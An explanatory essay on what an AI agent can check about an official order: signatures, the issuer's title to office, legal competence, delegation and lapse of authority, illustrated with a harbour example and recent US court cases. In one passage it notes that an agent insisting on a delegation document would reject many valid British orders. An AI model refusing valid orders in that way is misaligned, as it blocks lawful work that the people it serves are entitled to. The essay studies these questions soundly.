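# Authentic issuer and lawful competence: what an AI can check about an official order

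## What can be asked about an official order

An official order is a direction that a public official gives by virtue of their office. Examples include a judge's warrant to search a house, a tax office's demand for payment, a health inspector's notice that shuts a kitchen, and a general's command to move a battalion. Unlike a request or an employer's instruction to staff, an official order gets its force from a rule of public law, usually a constitution or a statute. That rule gives the office the power to make the order, and people who could otherwise ignore the official have to comply. An order usually also has a recipient, who stands between the official and the people it binds and puts it into effect, such as the bank clerk who freezes an account or the constable who makes an arrest.

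A recipient can now also be an AI agent, a program, usually running on a large language model, that takes actions through other software as well as answering questions. It can file a form, move money or cancel a booking. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a government in which agents working as investigators apply for a search warrant, gather the digital evidence and pass it to agents working as prosecutors, which draft the complaint for human lawyers to approve. Present uses are more limited. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, a trade-press article, reports that Virginia has used agents to scan regulatory documents. It also cites a World Economic Forum survey of 70 government functions that rated half of them ready for agents, with appointment management and document validation near the top. According to the article, more than half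 of US federal agencies are planning pilots with agents, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them.

An order reaches an agent as data, and the usual evidence of where data came from is a digital signature. The signatory has two matching keys, one private and one public. Signing software computes a short digest of the text and combines it with the private key; anyone with the public key can then test whether the text, signature and key match. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature that passes gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. These assurances depend on someone trustworthy vouching that the key belongs to the person named, typically by issuing a certificate, and on the private key staying secret. Without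 the first condition, in NIST's own example, anyone with a working pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The test shows directly only that the signer had control of the private key; that the owner signed is an inference. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logging in to online services, describe a similar limit: their protections work against the theft of a secret, but very few technical controls can detect an owner who willingly shares it. The test also doesn't establish legal power. The signature standard describes the owner of a key pair as "authorized", but this means authorized to use the keys, not to exercise a legal power such as arresting a suspect.

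### Five questions

A recipient who wants to know whether an order is good in law can ask five things about it, in this order.

1. Is the order authentic? Authenticity means that the order comes from the person or office it claims to come from, and that nobody has altered it.
2. Does the issuer hold the office? An issuer who lawfully holds it at the time of the order has title.
3. Does the office, or a delegation, give the power? Competence is the legal power of an office or person to make an order of this kind, on this subject, in this place, at this time. The word has nothing to do with skill: a brilliant official may lack competence and a hopeless one may have it.
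4. Did the issuer follow the required steps? A statute may demand a hearing, written reasons, a second signature or public notice.
5. Is the content lawful? Some things the law forbids whoever orders them and however carefully they prepare the order.

A yes to one question does not settle the next. Suppose a police chief's term ends on Friday, and on Monday he signs an order in his own name with a key that nobody has cancelled. The order is authentic because it comes from the man it names, but he no longer has title to the office. A properly appointed tax inspector who orders an airport closed has title but not competence. The transport minister may have the power to close the airport but use it without the public notice that the statute requires. Even with that notice, the minister's order could be unlawful in content, for instance if it turned away passengers of one religion.

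A no to one question also leaves the later questions open. An order from an official without competence may still be sensible, humane and properly reasoned. For example, a tax inspector has no power to close an airport, but closing it in a snowstorm is a good idea. An AI agent that refuses only harmful instructions would find no reason to refuse such an order. When an order is authentic but its issuer had no power to give it, the fault lies in title or competence, and neither a signature check nor a judgement about harm will detect it.

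Courts also treat several of these questions separately. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court of Justice review acts of EU institutions on four grounds: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or of the rules for applying them, and misuse of powers (European Union, 2012, consolidated text). The American statute on judicial review of federal agencies has a similar list (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Scope of review*, 2011). Under it, a court must set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority. The statute lists separately action taken without the required procedure and action otherwise "not in accordance with law". A challenger can therefore win on competence alone, without showing that the measure was unfair or badly prepared.

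The categories in these lists are not sharply separated. If a statute lets a minister close a port only after consulting the pilots, a lawyer can describe a closure without consultation as either a skipped step or an act outside the power. Misuse of powers means, roughly, using a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. Because the official has the power but uses it wrongly, misuse fits best under the lawfulness of the content, though not perfectly. Neither list has a separate heading for title, and one could treat a defective appointment as a way of lacking competence. Separating title from competence is still useful because the evidence for title is a record of appointment, while the evidence for competence is a statute or a delegation.

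Software engineers draw a similar distinction between authentication (establishing who someone is) and authorization (establishing what they may do). NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) puts the two under separate headings and lists open questions about AI agents under each, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to handle delegation when it acts on someone's behalf. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, argues that knowing who is acting is no longer enough. In Madhira's example, an agent may place single orders of up to 2,000 dollars but no more than 50,000 dollars' worth in a week. Establishing which agent sent an order does not show whether the order is within those limits. MeriTalk's *Gleason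 Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that Amy Gleason, administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, said in November 2026 that when someone sends an agent to deal with a government office, the system needs to establish who the person is and whether the agent has permission to act for them.

An agent's permission to act for an official is separate from the official's competence, meaning the official's power to give the order. A mayor can validly authorize an agent to act for the mayor's office and then instruct it to do something that only a court may order. The agent would pass every check on its permission, even though the mayor had no power to give that order.

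### The harbour director's closure order

An order can be authentic and come from a real office-holder but still lack competence. In an invented case, a statute lets a minister close a port for up to 14 days and delegate that power, which means letting another person exercise it within stated limits. A public register lists such delegations. The harbour director lawfully holds that post throughout, but has no power to close the port except what the minister delegates.

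| Date | What happens | What the register shows that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The minister delegates closures of up to 5 days to the harbour director | The delegation, with its 5-day limit |
| 9 June | The minister revokes the delegation, with immediate effect | The delegation, apparently still in force |
| 10 June | The director signs a closure order | The delegation, apparently still in force |
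| 12 June | The registrar enters the revocation | The revocation of 9 June |

The order of 10 June could have had two versions, one closing the port for seven days and the other for four. In both, the director's signature is genuine, the text is intact, the director has given the written reasons that the statute requires, and closing the port breaks no other law. Both orders still lack competence, because the minister had ended the delegation on 9 June. The seven-day order also exceeds the delegation, which never covered more than five days. The four-day order would have been valid if the director had signed it on 8 June.

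The minister could have made either order on 10 June with the wording, port and reasons unchanged, since both periods fall within 14 days. Competence depends on who makes which order and when, so a recipient cannot settle it by studying the order's text.

The two versions differ in what a recipient could have found out at the time. Anyone who looked up the delegation on 10 June could have seen that the seven-day closure exceeded its five-day limit. For the four-day closure, the register was wrong until 12 June, so a recipient who consulted it on the 10th would have found a delegation that covered the order. Everyone may have acted in good faith, since the director may not have opened the minister's letter. The example assumes the stricter rule that the power ends when the minister revokes it. Under a different statute, a revocation could take effect only when the registrar enters it, and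 the four-day order would then stand.

### When the recipient is software

Orders have always needed people to carry them out, and people sometimes refuse. In its January 2026 guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic notes that those who tried to seize power illegitimately needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and that AI systems could do that work instead. The company therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help even when the request comes from Anthropic. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that government AI agents should refuse to break the law, partly because they don't face punishment as people do. A soldier who obeys a president's order to kill a political rival risks prosecution, whereas an AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. Staff cuts may also weaken human checks unintentionally. Will (2026),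 in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, though other agencies are trying other ways to cope.

In the assassination example, the content of the order shows that something is wrong. The content of the port closure order does not, and if a human recipient had caught the problem, it would have been through luck and local knowledge. A clerk in the berthing office might have heard on 9 June that the ministry had taken the power back, or wondered why the director was suddenly closing the port for a week, and telephoned to ask. An agent that manages the berths has only the order, the signature and whatever records someone has connected to it. The signature is genuine, and on 10 June the register still lists the delegation.

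## Legal competence and orders that exceed it

After the minister revoked the delegation on 9 June, the harbour director could still write the same order and sign it with the same key, but he could no longer bind anyone with it. Competence is this ability to bind. It needs an exact description because everyday words such as "allowed" and "authorized" have several meanings.

### Power and permission

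In the standard analysis, given by the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld in 1913, a legal power is the ability to change someone's legal position (their rights, duties and permissions) by one's own deliberate act. A person who posts a letter accepting an offer of land uses such a power. Neither side owes anything until the letter is posted, and then one owes the land and the other owes the price. A sheriff with a court's writ has the power to sell a debtor's land and so end her ownership, whether she agrees or not.

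Hohfeld also named the position of the other party. If someone else can change your legal position, you are under a liability, which is not yet a duty. A citizen who qualifies for jury service is liable to serve, but she need not turn up until the court summons her. If the other person cannot change your position, you have an immunity. In the harbour example, a ship's captain is under a liability to the minister, so the captain may sail until the minister closes the port and must then stay put. The captain has an immunity against a tax inspector, whose orders to close the port would not change the captain's duties.

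The legal power to do something is separate from permission to do it. Hohfeld imagined a landowner who promises a neighbour not to sell to a certain buyer. If the landowner breaks the promise and sells to that buyer, the buyer still becomes the owner, and the neighbour can sue. The promise removed the landowner's permission to make the sale but not his power to make it.

An official can have the legal power to give an order that her instructions forbid. Suppose a statute gives a port's duty officer the power to close it, but the ministry's internal rules forbid her to do so without telephoning the minister. If she closes the port without calling, she has broken her instructions and may lose her job, but captains still have to obey the closure. A recipient who checked only the ministry's rules would wrongly conclude that the closure bound nobody. Conversely, a coastguard officer may be free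 to advise captains not to sail, but they don't have to follow the advice.

Legal philosophers disagree about what kind of rule confers a power. Some reduce it to a command addressed to everyone else ("obey the minister's orders about ports") or to a permission ("the minister may give such orders"). Others treat it as a separate kind of rule. The duty officer is a problem for the permission theory, because her order binds although she had no permission to give it. The command theory explains her case better, but it describes the power only through other people's duties and leaves out what the office-holder can do. If power-conferring rules are a separate kind, an official who exceeds her competence need not have broken any rule. She has tried to do something and failed, like a person who signs a will without the witnesses the law requires, and so commits no offence but does not make a valid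 will.

### Where a competence ends

An official who wants to bind others needs a legal source for that power, whereas a private person may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. Bloch and Katz (2026), in *Taking Legality Seriously*, call this requirement that all government action trace back to a valid legal authority the principle of legality. They argue that it underlies every legal system, including the American one, where lawyers use other names for it, such as "faithful execution". The harbour director's order would have to trace back to the minister's delegation, from there to the statute, and from the statute to the constitution that lets a parliament make statutes. If any of these links fails, the director lacks competence to issue the order.

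Such a source always confers a limited power. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes legal authority as relational, in that someone has it over particular people and about particular matters. It also depends on the norms of a legal system. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross divided the conditions of competence into three: who may make the new rule or order, by what procedure, and what it may be about. Administrative lawyers more often speak of limits of person, subject, place and time. The port statute can illustrate each of these limits.

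| Limit | What a recipient has to find out | A port order that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Does the rule give the power to this office, directly or through a delegation? | The harbour director closes the port with no delegation from the minister |
| Subject | Does the rule cover this kind of measure? | The minister uses the ports statute to close an airport |
| Place | Does the rule apply here? | The minister closes a port in a region that runs its own harbours |
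| Time | Is the rule in force, and does the measure respect any time limit? | The minister closes the port for 15 days, and the statute allows 14 |

In Hohfeld's terms, competence is therefore a power to change people's legal position by an order within these four limits. The order must fall within all four limits of a single rule that is in force when the issuer makes it. If one statute allows a minister to close ports for 14 days and another allows her to close airports for two days, she cannot combine them to close an airport for 14 days.

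Alf Ross's list includes procedure, which the five questions about an order keep separate from competence because the evidence for it is found elsewhere, in minutes, notices and signatures. Which heading a limit falls under matters less. In *Directives and Norms* (1968), Ross finds three elements in what a norm tells people to do: the subject who must act, the situation in which they must act, and the theme, meaning the action itself. He concedes that the borders between them are partly arbitrary. A rule for British fishermen over thirty can treat age as part of the subject or the situation. Similarly, a limit on night-time closures could go under subject or time, and the recipient has to check it either way.

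### Having no power and misusing one

Lawyers call an order that exceeds competence ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". In its narrow sense, the term means that the issuer had no power to make that kind of order. The tax inspector's order closing the airport is ultra vires in this sense, and so is the minister's order closing the port for 15 days.

In the broad sense, an order is also ultra vires when the issuer had the power but misused it. Suppose the statute lets the minister close the port for five days, and she does so to punish a shipping company that gave money to a rival party. An English court could still hold that she acted outside her powers, because Parliament did not give her the power for that purpose. It could hold the same of a decision that rests on irrelevant matters, ignores relevant ones or denies an affected person a fair hearing.

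Much of the broad sense in English law comes from the Anisminic case of 1969. A British company had lost property in Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt later paid Britain compensation, which the Foreign Compensation Commission distributed under a statute. The Commission rejected the company's claim because an Egyptian organisation had since acquired the property, and the Commission read its rules as requiring any such successor to be British. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the successor's nationality did not matter where the original owner made the claim.

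The statute also barred courts from questioning the Commission's determinations, but the Lords held that a decision resting on that misreading fell outside the Commission's power and so was not a determination. The Commission's power to decide the company's claim was not in doubt, but it had asked the wrong question while deciding it. Later English courts drew from the case the general rule that an error of law that affects the outcome ordinarily takes a decision outside the decision-maker's power.

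The broad sense of "ultra vires" suits a court that wants to control misuse of power even under a statute meant to exclude judicial review. It is less useful to the recipient of an order, because the term may then mean that the issuer lacked the power, skipped a hearing or had a bad motive. EU law distinguishes more of these faults because it has separate grounds of challenge.

The narrow sense is also easier to check, because the evidence is usually public. A clerk or a program can compare a 15-day closure with a 14-day limit without knowing anything about the minister. The politically motivated closure would pass this check. To find the fault, someone would need the minister's correspondence or a pattern of closures that hit only her opponents.

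The line blurs when a power exists only if some fact exists. Three versions of the port statute show how much depends on the drafting:

- "The minister may close the port if a storm endangers shipping." Closing it on a calm day is then ultra vires in the narrow sense, although the order may look exactly like a valid one. The recipient has to check the weather.
- "The minister may close the port if satisfied that a storm endangers shipping." The power now depends on what the minister believed, and a court will ask whether she believed it honestly and had reasonable grounds. These questions resemble the ones about misuse.
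- "The minister may close the port after declaring a storm emergency." A recipient can look for the declaration. Whether a court may ask if there was really a storm is a further question that the wording leaves open.

Statutes on national emergencies often combine these forms, and two recent orders by President Donald Trump relied on such statutes. Both orders were authentic, and Trump held the office when he issued them. Even a perfect register of office-holders would not have settled either case, because the disputes were about what a statute meant.

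### The tariff orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president act against foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. He put a 25 percent duty on most Canadian and Mexican imports. He also set tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and after several increases the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and 12 states sued, arguing that IEEPA gave the President no power to impose the tariffs.

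They won in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that decide what the statute means. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. The ruling is final on this question. The tariffs had stayed in effect until then because the lower courts had paused their own decisions against them (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

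The US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and a tariff is a tax on imports. The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had to find a grant of the power in IEEPA. The statute lists nine verbs for what the President may do, including "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", and applies them to "importation", among other things. The government read "regulate … importation" to include taxing imports. It argued that "regulate" falls between "compel" and "prohibit", so a president who may ban a product may take the milder step of putting a tariff on it. It also had a precedent from 1975, when an appeals court read the same words in an earlier statute to allow limited tariffs imposed by President Nixon. Congress used those words again in IEEPA two years later.

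The majority replied that the long list of powers in IEEPA mentions neither tariffs nor duties, which Congress names expressly when it delegates the power to impose them. The government could not identify another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It conceded, for instance, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made the statute partly unconstitutional. A single appeals-court decision, which was expressly limited, was not enough to give "regulate" a settled meaning. No president in the statute's half century had used it to impose tariffs.

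The majority rejected the government's argument that a power to ban includes a power to tax, because a tariff raises revenue for the Treasury and so differs in kind from a ban. A severe legal power does not ordinarily include every milder one. A judge who may send someone to prison for a year cannot instead order him to paint the courthouse. The dissenters accepted the government's argument, which is not absurd, since an importer might well prefer a tariff to a ban.

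The six justices in the majority disagreed on the method. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of exceptional economic or political importance. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result. Gorsuch doubted that ordinary interpretation did so. He wrote that tariffs do "regulate" imports in ordinary speech, and that the same colleagues had read equally broad language generously in earlier cases about vaccination and student debt.

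The doctrine complicates any check on competence, because courts demand a clearer statute for a more important order. Bloch and Katz defend a version of this idea and describe legality as a sliding scale, on which an agency should be able to show a clear mandate to set air-quality standards for an entire industry but should not need one to order paper clips. They find similar tests in France, Germany, Israel, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, but they criticise the American version for lacking clear limits, which makes its results hard to predict. In the tariff case, all six justices in the majority joined a holding that excludes tariffs of any size under IEEPA, so the size of the measures was not decisive for the majority as a whole.

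Other tariff statutes have limits that are much easier to check. Roberts cites one that caps the duty at 15 percent and its duration at 150 days. A program could reject a 20 percent duty under that statute without interpreting its verbs. Others require an investigation, public hearings or consultation with the country concerned. Kavanaugh suggested in dissent that the President could have imposed most or all of the same tariffs under other statutes, and the majority declined to speculate. If Kavanaugh was right, the same tariffs might be within the President's power under one statute and outside it under another. A recipient checking a tariff order therefore has to know which statute it rests on.

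One of the courts in the litigation also lacked the power to decide its case. The businesses in *Learning Resources* had sued in the federal district court in Washington, which concluded, as the Supreme Court later did, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. But Congress has given cases of this sort exclusively to the Court of International Trade, where the other group of plaintiffs had sued. The Supreme Court therefore vacated the district court's judgment and ordered it to dismiss the case.

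### The National Guard orders

On 4 October 2025 Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect federal staff and property around Chicago, where protesters had obstructed immigration officers. He called up members of the Texas Guard a day later. The National Guard is a reserve force that normally serves under state governors, but Trump relied on a statute that lets the President take control of it when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". Illinois sued, and a district judge blocked both the call-up and the deployment. A federal appeals court then let the Guard members remain under federal control within Illinois but kept the ban on deploying them.

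The government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to suspend the district judge's order while the case continued, and the Court refused on 23 December in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) gives the vote as six to three. The Court's text lists Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch as dissenters and Kavanaugh as agreeing with the result on narrower grounds, so five justices supported the unsigned opinion. Unlike the tariff ruling, this one is provisional. The Court described the case as at a "preliminary stage" and said only what the statute "likely" means.

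The dispute turned on "regular forces". The government took the phrase to mean civilian federal officers, such as immigration agents, so that the President could call up the Guard when those officers could not cope. The Court thought that it likely means the regular military, and its reasoning then ran as follows:

1. If "regular forces" means the military, the President must be unable to execute the laws with the military.
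2. That condition likely makes sense only where the military could lawfully execute the laws in the first place.
3. A separate statute, the Posse Comitatus Act, forbids the military to execute the laws unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it.
4. The President had invoked no statute that makes such an exception. He relied instead on an inherent constitutional power to use troops to protect federal staff and property.
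5. The government itself maintained that such protection does not count as "executing the laws" under the Posse Comitatus Act. If so, it is hard to see how it could count as executing the laws under the Guard statute.

Alito attacked the second and fifth steps. He argued that people call themselves "unable" to do something when a legal rule stops them, as when a driver with a suspended licence is unable to drive to work, so a president whom the law prevents from using the army could be "unable" in the statute's sense. He also thought the same phrase could have different meanings in the two statutes, since the Court's reading would oddly let the Guard arrest immigrants for deportation but not protect a federal building. Kavanaugh agreed with the Court about "regular forces" but worried about emergencies. If a mob threatened a federal courthouse and the army could not arrive in time, the Court's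 reasoning would presumably prevent the President from using this statute to send the Guard. Kavanaugh would have rejected the request only because the President did not appear to have determined that the military, rather than civilian officers, was unable to execute the laws.

The dispute was also about the facts and who judges them. The statute also allows a call-up when there is a rebellion or a danger of one. According to WTTW News' *Supreme Court Upholds Block of Trump’s National Guard Deployment*, the district judge found "no credible evidence" of such a danger in Illinois, and no evidence that the President was unable to execute the laws with the regular forces. Alito objected that she should have deferred to the President. He cited *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 case in which the Supreme Court held that the decision whether an emergency justified calling out the militia "belongs exclusively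 to the President". He also described at length the attacks on officers and vehicles around Chicago, which he thought met the test even without deference.

The majority expressly left open whether courts may review the President's findings. If *Martin* still governs, the Guard statute works like the port statute that requires only a declaration, and a recipient need only find the President's determination. If courts may examine the facts, the recipient would need to know how dangerous the streets of Chicago were and perhaps, on the Court's reading of "regular forces", what the army could have done to help. Alito doubted that any court could answer that second question, since it would require surveying the country's military needs.

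### Judging competence before a court does

A recipient usually has to judge an order before any court has ruled on it. Ross argues that only a court can decide that a will or a contract is invalid, and that a lawyer who calls it invalid is either predicting what a court would hold or urging the court to hold it. On this view, an AI agent that calls an order ultra vires is predicting how a court would rule, and whether it may act on that prediction is a separate question.

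Courts describe their rulings as stating what the law already was. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which implies that the President had lacked the power from the start. On this view, someone who said so in 2025 was right about the law, not just lucky with a prediction. In practice, the recipient of an order still has to estimate how the competent court would decide the question if it had to, and that task is much the same whether a claim about competence is a statement of law or a prediction of a ruling.

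The reliability of that estimate depends on the type of limit. It is close to certain for a 15-day closure under a statute that allows 14 days. The tariff question was harder. Three courts had ruled against the President before the case reached the Supreme Court, but four appeals judges and then three justices thought that IEEPA authorized the tariffs. A careful reader in late 2025 could have judged the orders probably invalid, but had good reason not to be more confident than that.

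The Guard case would have been even harder to judge. In the lower courts, Illinois and the federal government agreed that "regular forces" meant civilian officers. The district judge disagreed, but Illinois did not defend her reading on appeal. The legal newsletter Law Dork reports that Marty Lederman, a law professor who was not a party to the case, brought the argument against the civilian reading to the Supreme Court in his own brief. The justices then asked both sides to address it. A recipient who had read only the two sides' lower-court arguments would have seen them agree on a reading that six justices later thought was probably wrong.

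## Appointment, delegation, lapse and revocation

Nobody disputed that Donald Trump was president when he signed the tariff and National Guard orders, so the courts only had to decide what a president may do. Most official orders come from lower-ranking officials who get their power from someone else, so a recipient also has to ask how they got it. A federal prosecutor in the United States gets it in up to four steps.

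1. A statute creates a power. Congress has provided for the prosecution of federal crimes in each federal district.
2. An office holds the power. In each district it is the office of US attorney, which continues to exist when nobody occupies it.
3. An appointment fills the office. The President nominates a US attorney and the Senate confirms the choice.
4. A delegation may pass the power on. The Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, may let any of its officers or employees perform any of the Attorney General's functions.

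A defect at one step affects every later step. If the minister's appointment in the harbour example had been void, the delegation to the director would have been void from the start, even though the director was properly appointed and had a signed document. Only a rule like the de facto officer doctrine, which upholds some acts of people who merely appear to hold an office, could have saved the delegation.

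### Acting officers

Replacing a senior official can take months, so the law usually lets an acting officer perform the duties of the vacant office without being permanently appointed to it. Acting officers normally have the full powers of the office, so the word "acting" before a title does not make an order weaker. There is probably a limit on how long they can serve, though, and that limit can be checked.

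Two federal statutes cover vacant US attorney posts. Section 546 of title 28 of the US Code lets the Attorney General appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 covers acting officers across the executive branch. The first assistant, meaning the deputy, takes over by default when the office-holder dies, resigns or cannot do the job. The President may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or one of certain senior employees. Acting service generally ends 210 days after the vacancy arises, but it can continue while the Senate considers a nominee. A recipient therefore needs the date of the vacancy and the status of any nomination to check whether an acting officer can still serve.

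The Justice Department used both statutes in Nevada in 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada (2025), the US attorney resigned on 17 January and his first assistant automatically became acting US attorney. In March, Attorney General Pam Bondi appointed Sigal Chattah as interim US attorney. Chattah resigned just before her 120 days ran out in July, and Bondi made her first assistant. To free that post, Bondi gave the existing first assistant the title "Executive U.S. Attorney", according to *United States v. Jackson*, a filing published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The department then treated Chattah as acting US attorney by default. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight* that this stopped Nevada's judges from choosing a replacement.

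Chattah's authority as acting US attorney depended on whether "first assistant" means only the person who was deputy when the office fell vacant or includes anyone who becomes deputy later. In *USA v. Jackson* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Attorney General cannot make someone acting US attorney by naming them first assistant after the office falls vacant. The broader reading, which the government favors, would let the Attorney General put almost anyone in charge without Senate confirmation, and the limits on whom the President may choose would matter little. The government replies that administrations of both parties have made such appointments for 25 years without serious objection.

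A similar case from New York raises the question of whether a delegation can replace an appointment. CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026) reports that the top federal prosecutor in the north of the state was serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed the state's attorney general. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice asks whether someone who is not a valid acting officer may still be delegated all the duties of the vacant office that are not exclusive to it. If so, a person could lack title to the office of US attorney and still have the competence to do most of the job. A recipient who has established that the signer does not hold the office would still have to look for a delegation.

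Neither question has a final answer. Sheehan (2026), in *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors*, an opinion article written with AI assistance, says the justices were due to consider on 4 December 2026 whether to hear the two cases. Chattah remained in office because the ruling against her was on hold. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court temporarily pauses order disqualifying L.A.’s top federal prosecutor* (2026), the Ninth Circuit also let Bill Essayli continue in Los Angeles after a judge found he was serving illegally. The pause temporarily suspends the order removing him from two prosecutions, but it does not establish that he holds the office lawfully. A recipient who finds the ruling against him therefore also has to find the later order that suspended it.

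### Passing a power on

The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that a delegate cannot delegate. If a legislature gives a power to a particular person or body, the courts presume that it intended them to use it themselves, perhaps because of their judgement or because they answer to the public. The presumption does not apply if the statute allows delegation, expressly or by implication. It is strongest for decisions that resemble a court's, such as imposing punishments.

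The English case of *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953) illustrates the presumption. A statutory scheme let a national board delegate its power to discipline dockworkers to local boards. The London board left that power to its port manager, who suspended several men in a dispute over unloading sugar. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect, because nothing in the scheme let a local board delegate the power further. A docker who checked only whether the local board had the power to suspend him would have missed the defect.

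American courts start from a different presumption when the delegate works inside the same agency. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court said that an agency may normally delegate to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but may not normally delegate to outsiders without Congress's permission. The Federal Communications Commission had therefore gone too far when it let state regulators decide which parts of their networks telephone companies had to share with competitors. When a statute does not mention delegation, the presumption for or against it can therefore depend on the legal system.

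British officials can often exercise a minister's powers without a delegation. During the Second World War, officials requisitioned a factory from Carltona, a food company, using a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The company objected that a civil servant had signed the notice and that the commissioners had never considered the matter. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so their officials act for them. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

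Under this Carltona principle, the civil servant is not a delegate, so the maxim about delegates does not apply. There may also be no delegation document to check. An order that an official signs for the Secretary of State can be valid even if no register lists the official, so an AI agent that insisted on seeing a delegation would reject many valid British orders. The principle does not automatically extend to bodies outside ministerial departments, such as the dock board, and a statute can exclude it by requiring the minister to decide in person.

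In *R v Adams* (2020), the United Kingdom's Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to decide personally whether to detain someone without trial. The legislation let a junior minister sign a detention order but gave the decision to the Secretary of State. In 1973 a junior minister had signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, and Adams was convicted of twice trying to escape from lawful custody. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered his case, so the Court ruled that the detention had been unlawful and quashed the convictions. A prison guard could not have found the fault by checking the signature, because the legislation allowed the junior minister to sign.

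French administrative law distinguishes two kinds of delegation. A delegation of signature (*délégation de signature*) lets someone sign in the delegator's name. The delegator keeps the power and can still make any of the decisions personally. A delegation of power (*délégation de pouvoir*) transfers the power itself, and the delegator cannot use it while the delegation lasts.

Suppose a French minister delegates port closures to a regional official and then personally signs an order closing a port. If this was a delegation of signature, the order is within the minister's competence. If it was a delegation of power, the competence has passed to the official, and the minister would have to end the delegation before closing the port. A recipient therefore cannot assume that a superior always has the powers of subordinates.

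### How authority ends

An appointment or delegation that was valid when made may have ended by the time of the order. The five common ways this happens are revocation and four forms of lapse.

- **A fixed term runs out.** The end date on the document is not always the end of the power, however. A Senate-confirmed US attorney has a four-year term, but the statute tells the holder to continue until a successor takes over.
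- **A condition ends it.** An interim US attorney loses the post before the 120 days are up if a Senate-confirmed one arrives. A delegation for use in an emergency gives no power once the emergency is over.
- **Someone revokes it.** The revocation also needs a person with the power to make it, and the law has to fix when it takes effect, which could be on signature, on notice to the delegate or on publication.
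- **The delegator leaves.** In some legal systems this ends the delegation, and in others it does not.
- **The legislature repeals the statute behind it.** If the legislature puts a similar provision in its place, the delegation may survive. The UK's Interpretation Act 1978 treats things done under the old provision as done under the new one if the new one would have allowed them.

What happens to a delegation when the delegator leaves depends on whether the law treats it as a personal arrangement or as an act of the office. French case law treats a delegation of signature as personal, so it lapses when either the delegator or the delegate changes, whereas a delegation of power goes from one office to another and survives both changes. In the United States, a federal appeals court took the second view of officials' acts in general in *Champaign County v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration*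 (1979), saying that they stay in effect after the official leaves until a successor changes them.

If delegations lapse when a minister leaves, new ministers are protected from having their names on decisions by people they did not choose, but a ministry may have nobody who can sign routine papers on the morning after a reshuffle. A French decree of 27 July 2005 therefore makes an exception for senior officials such as the heads of ministry departments, who can keep signing after the minister changes unless the new minister withdraws their authority. To apply the French rules, a recipient needs to know the kind of delegation, the delegate's post and the date on which the minister left.

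A revocation can turn out to be unlawful. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that the Justice Department dismissed a federal prosecutor in Manhattan in July 2025 without giving a reason. The department claimed that the Constitution lets the President remove such officials without restriction. Judge Jesse Furman disagreed and reinstated her retroactively, from the dismissal until 20 December, when she took another job. A staff list from that autumn would have correctly shown that she no longer worked there, but under the later ruling she still legally held the post. Cancelling an official's signing key is a separate technical step from removing the official, and either can happen without the other.

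### The appointment of Lindsey Halligan

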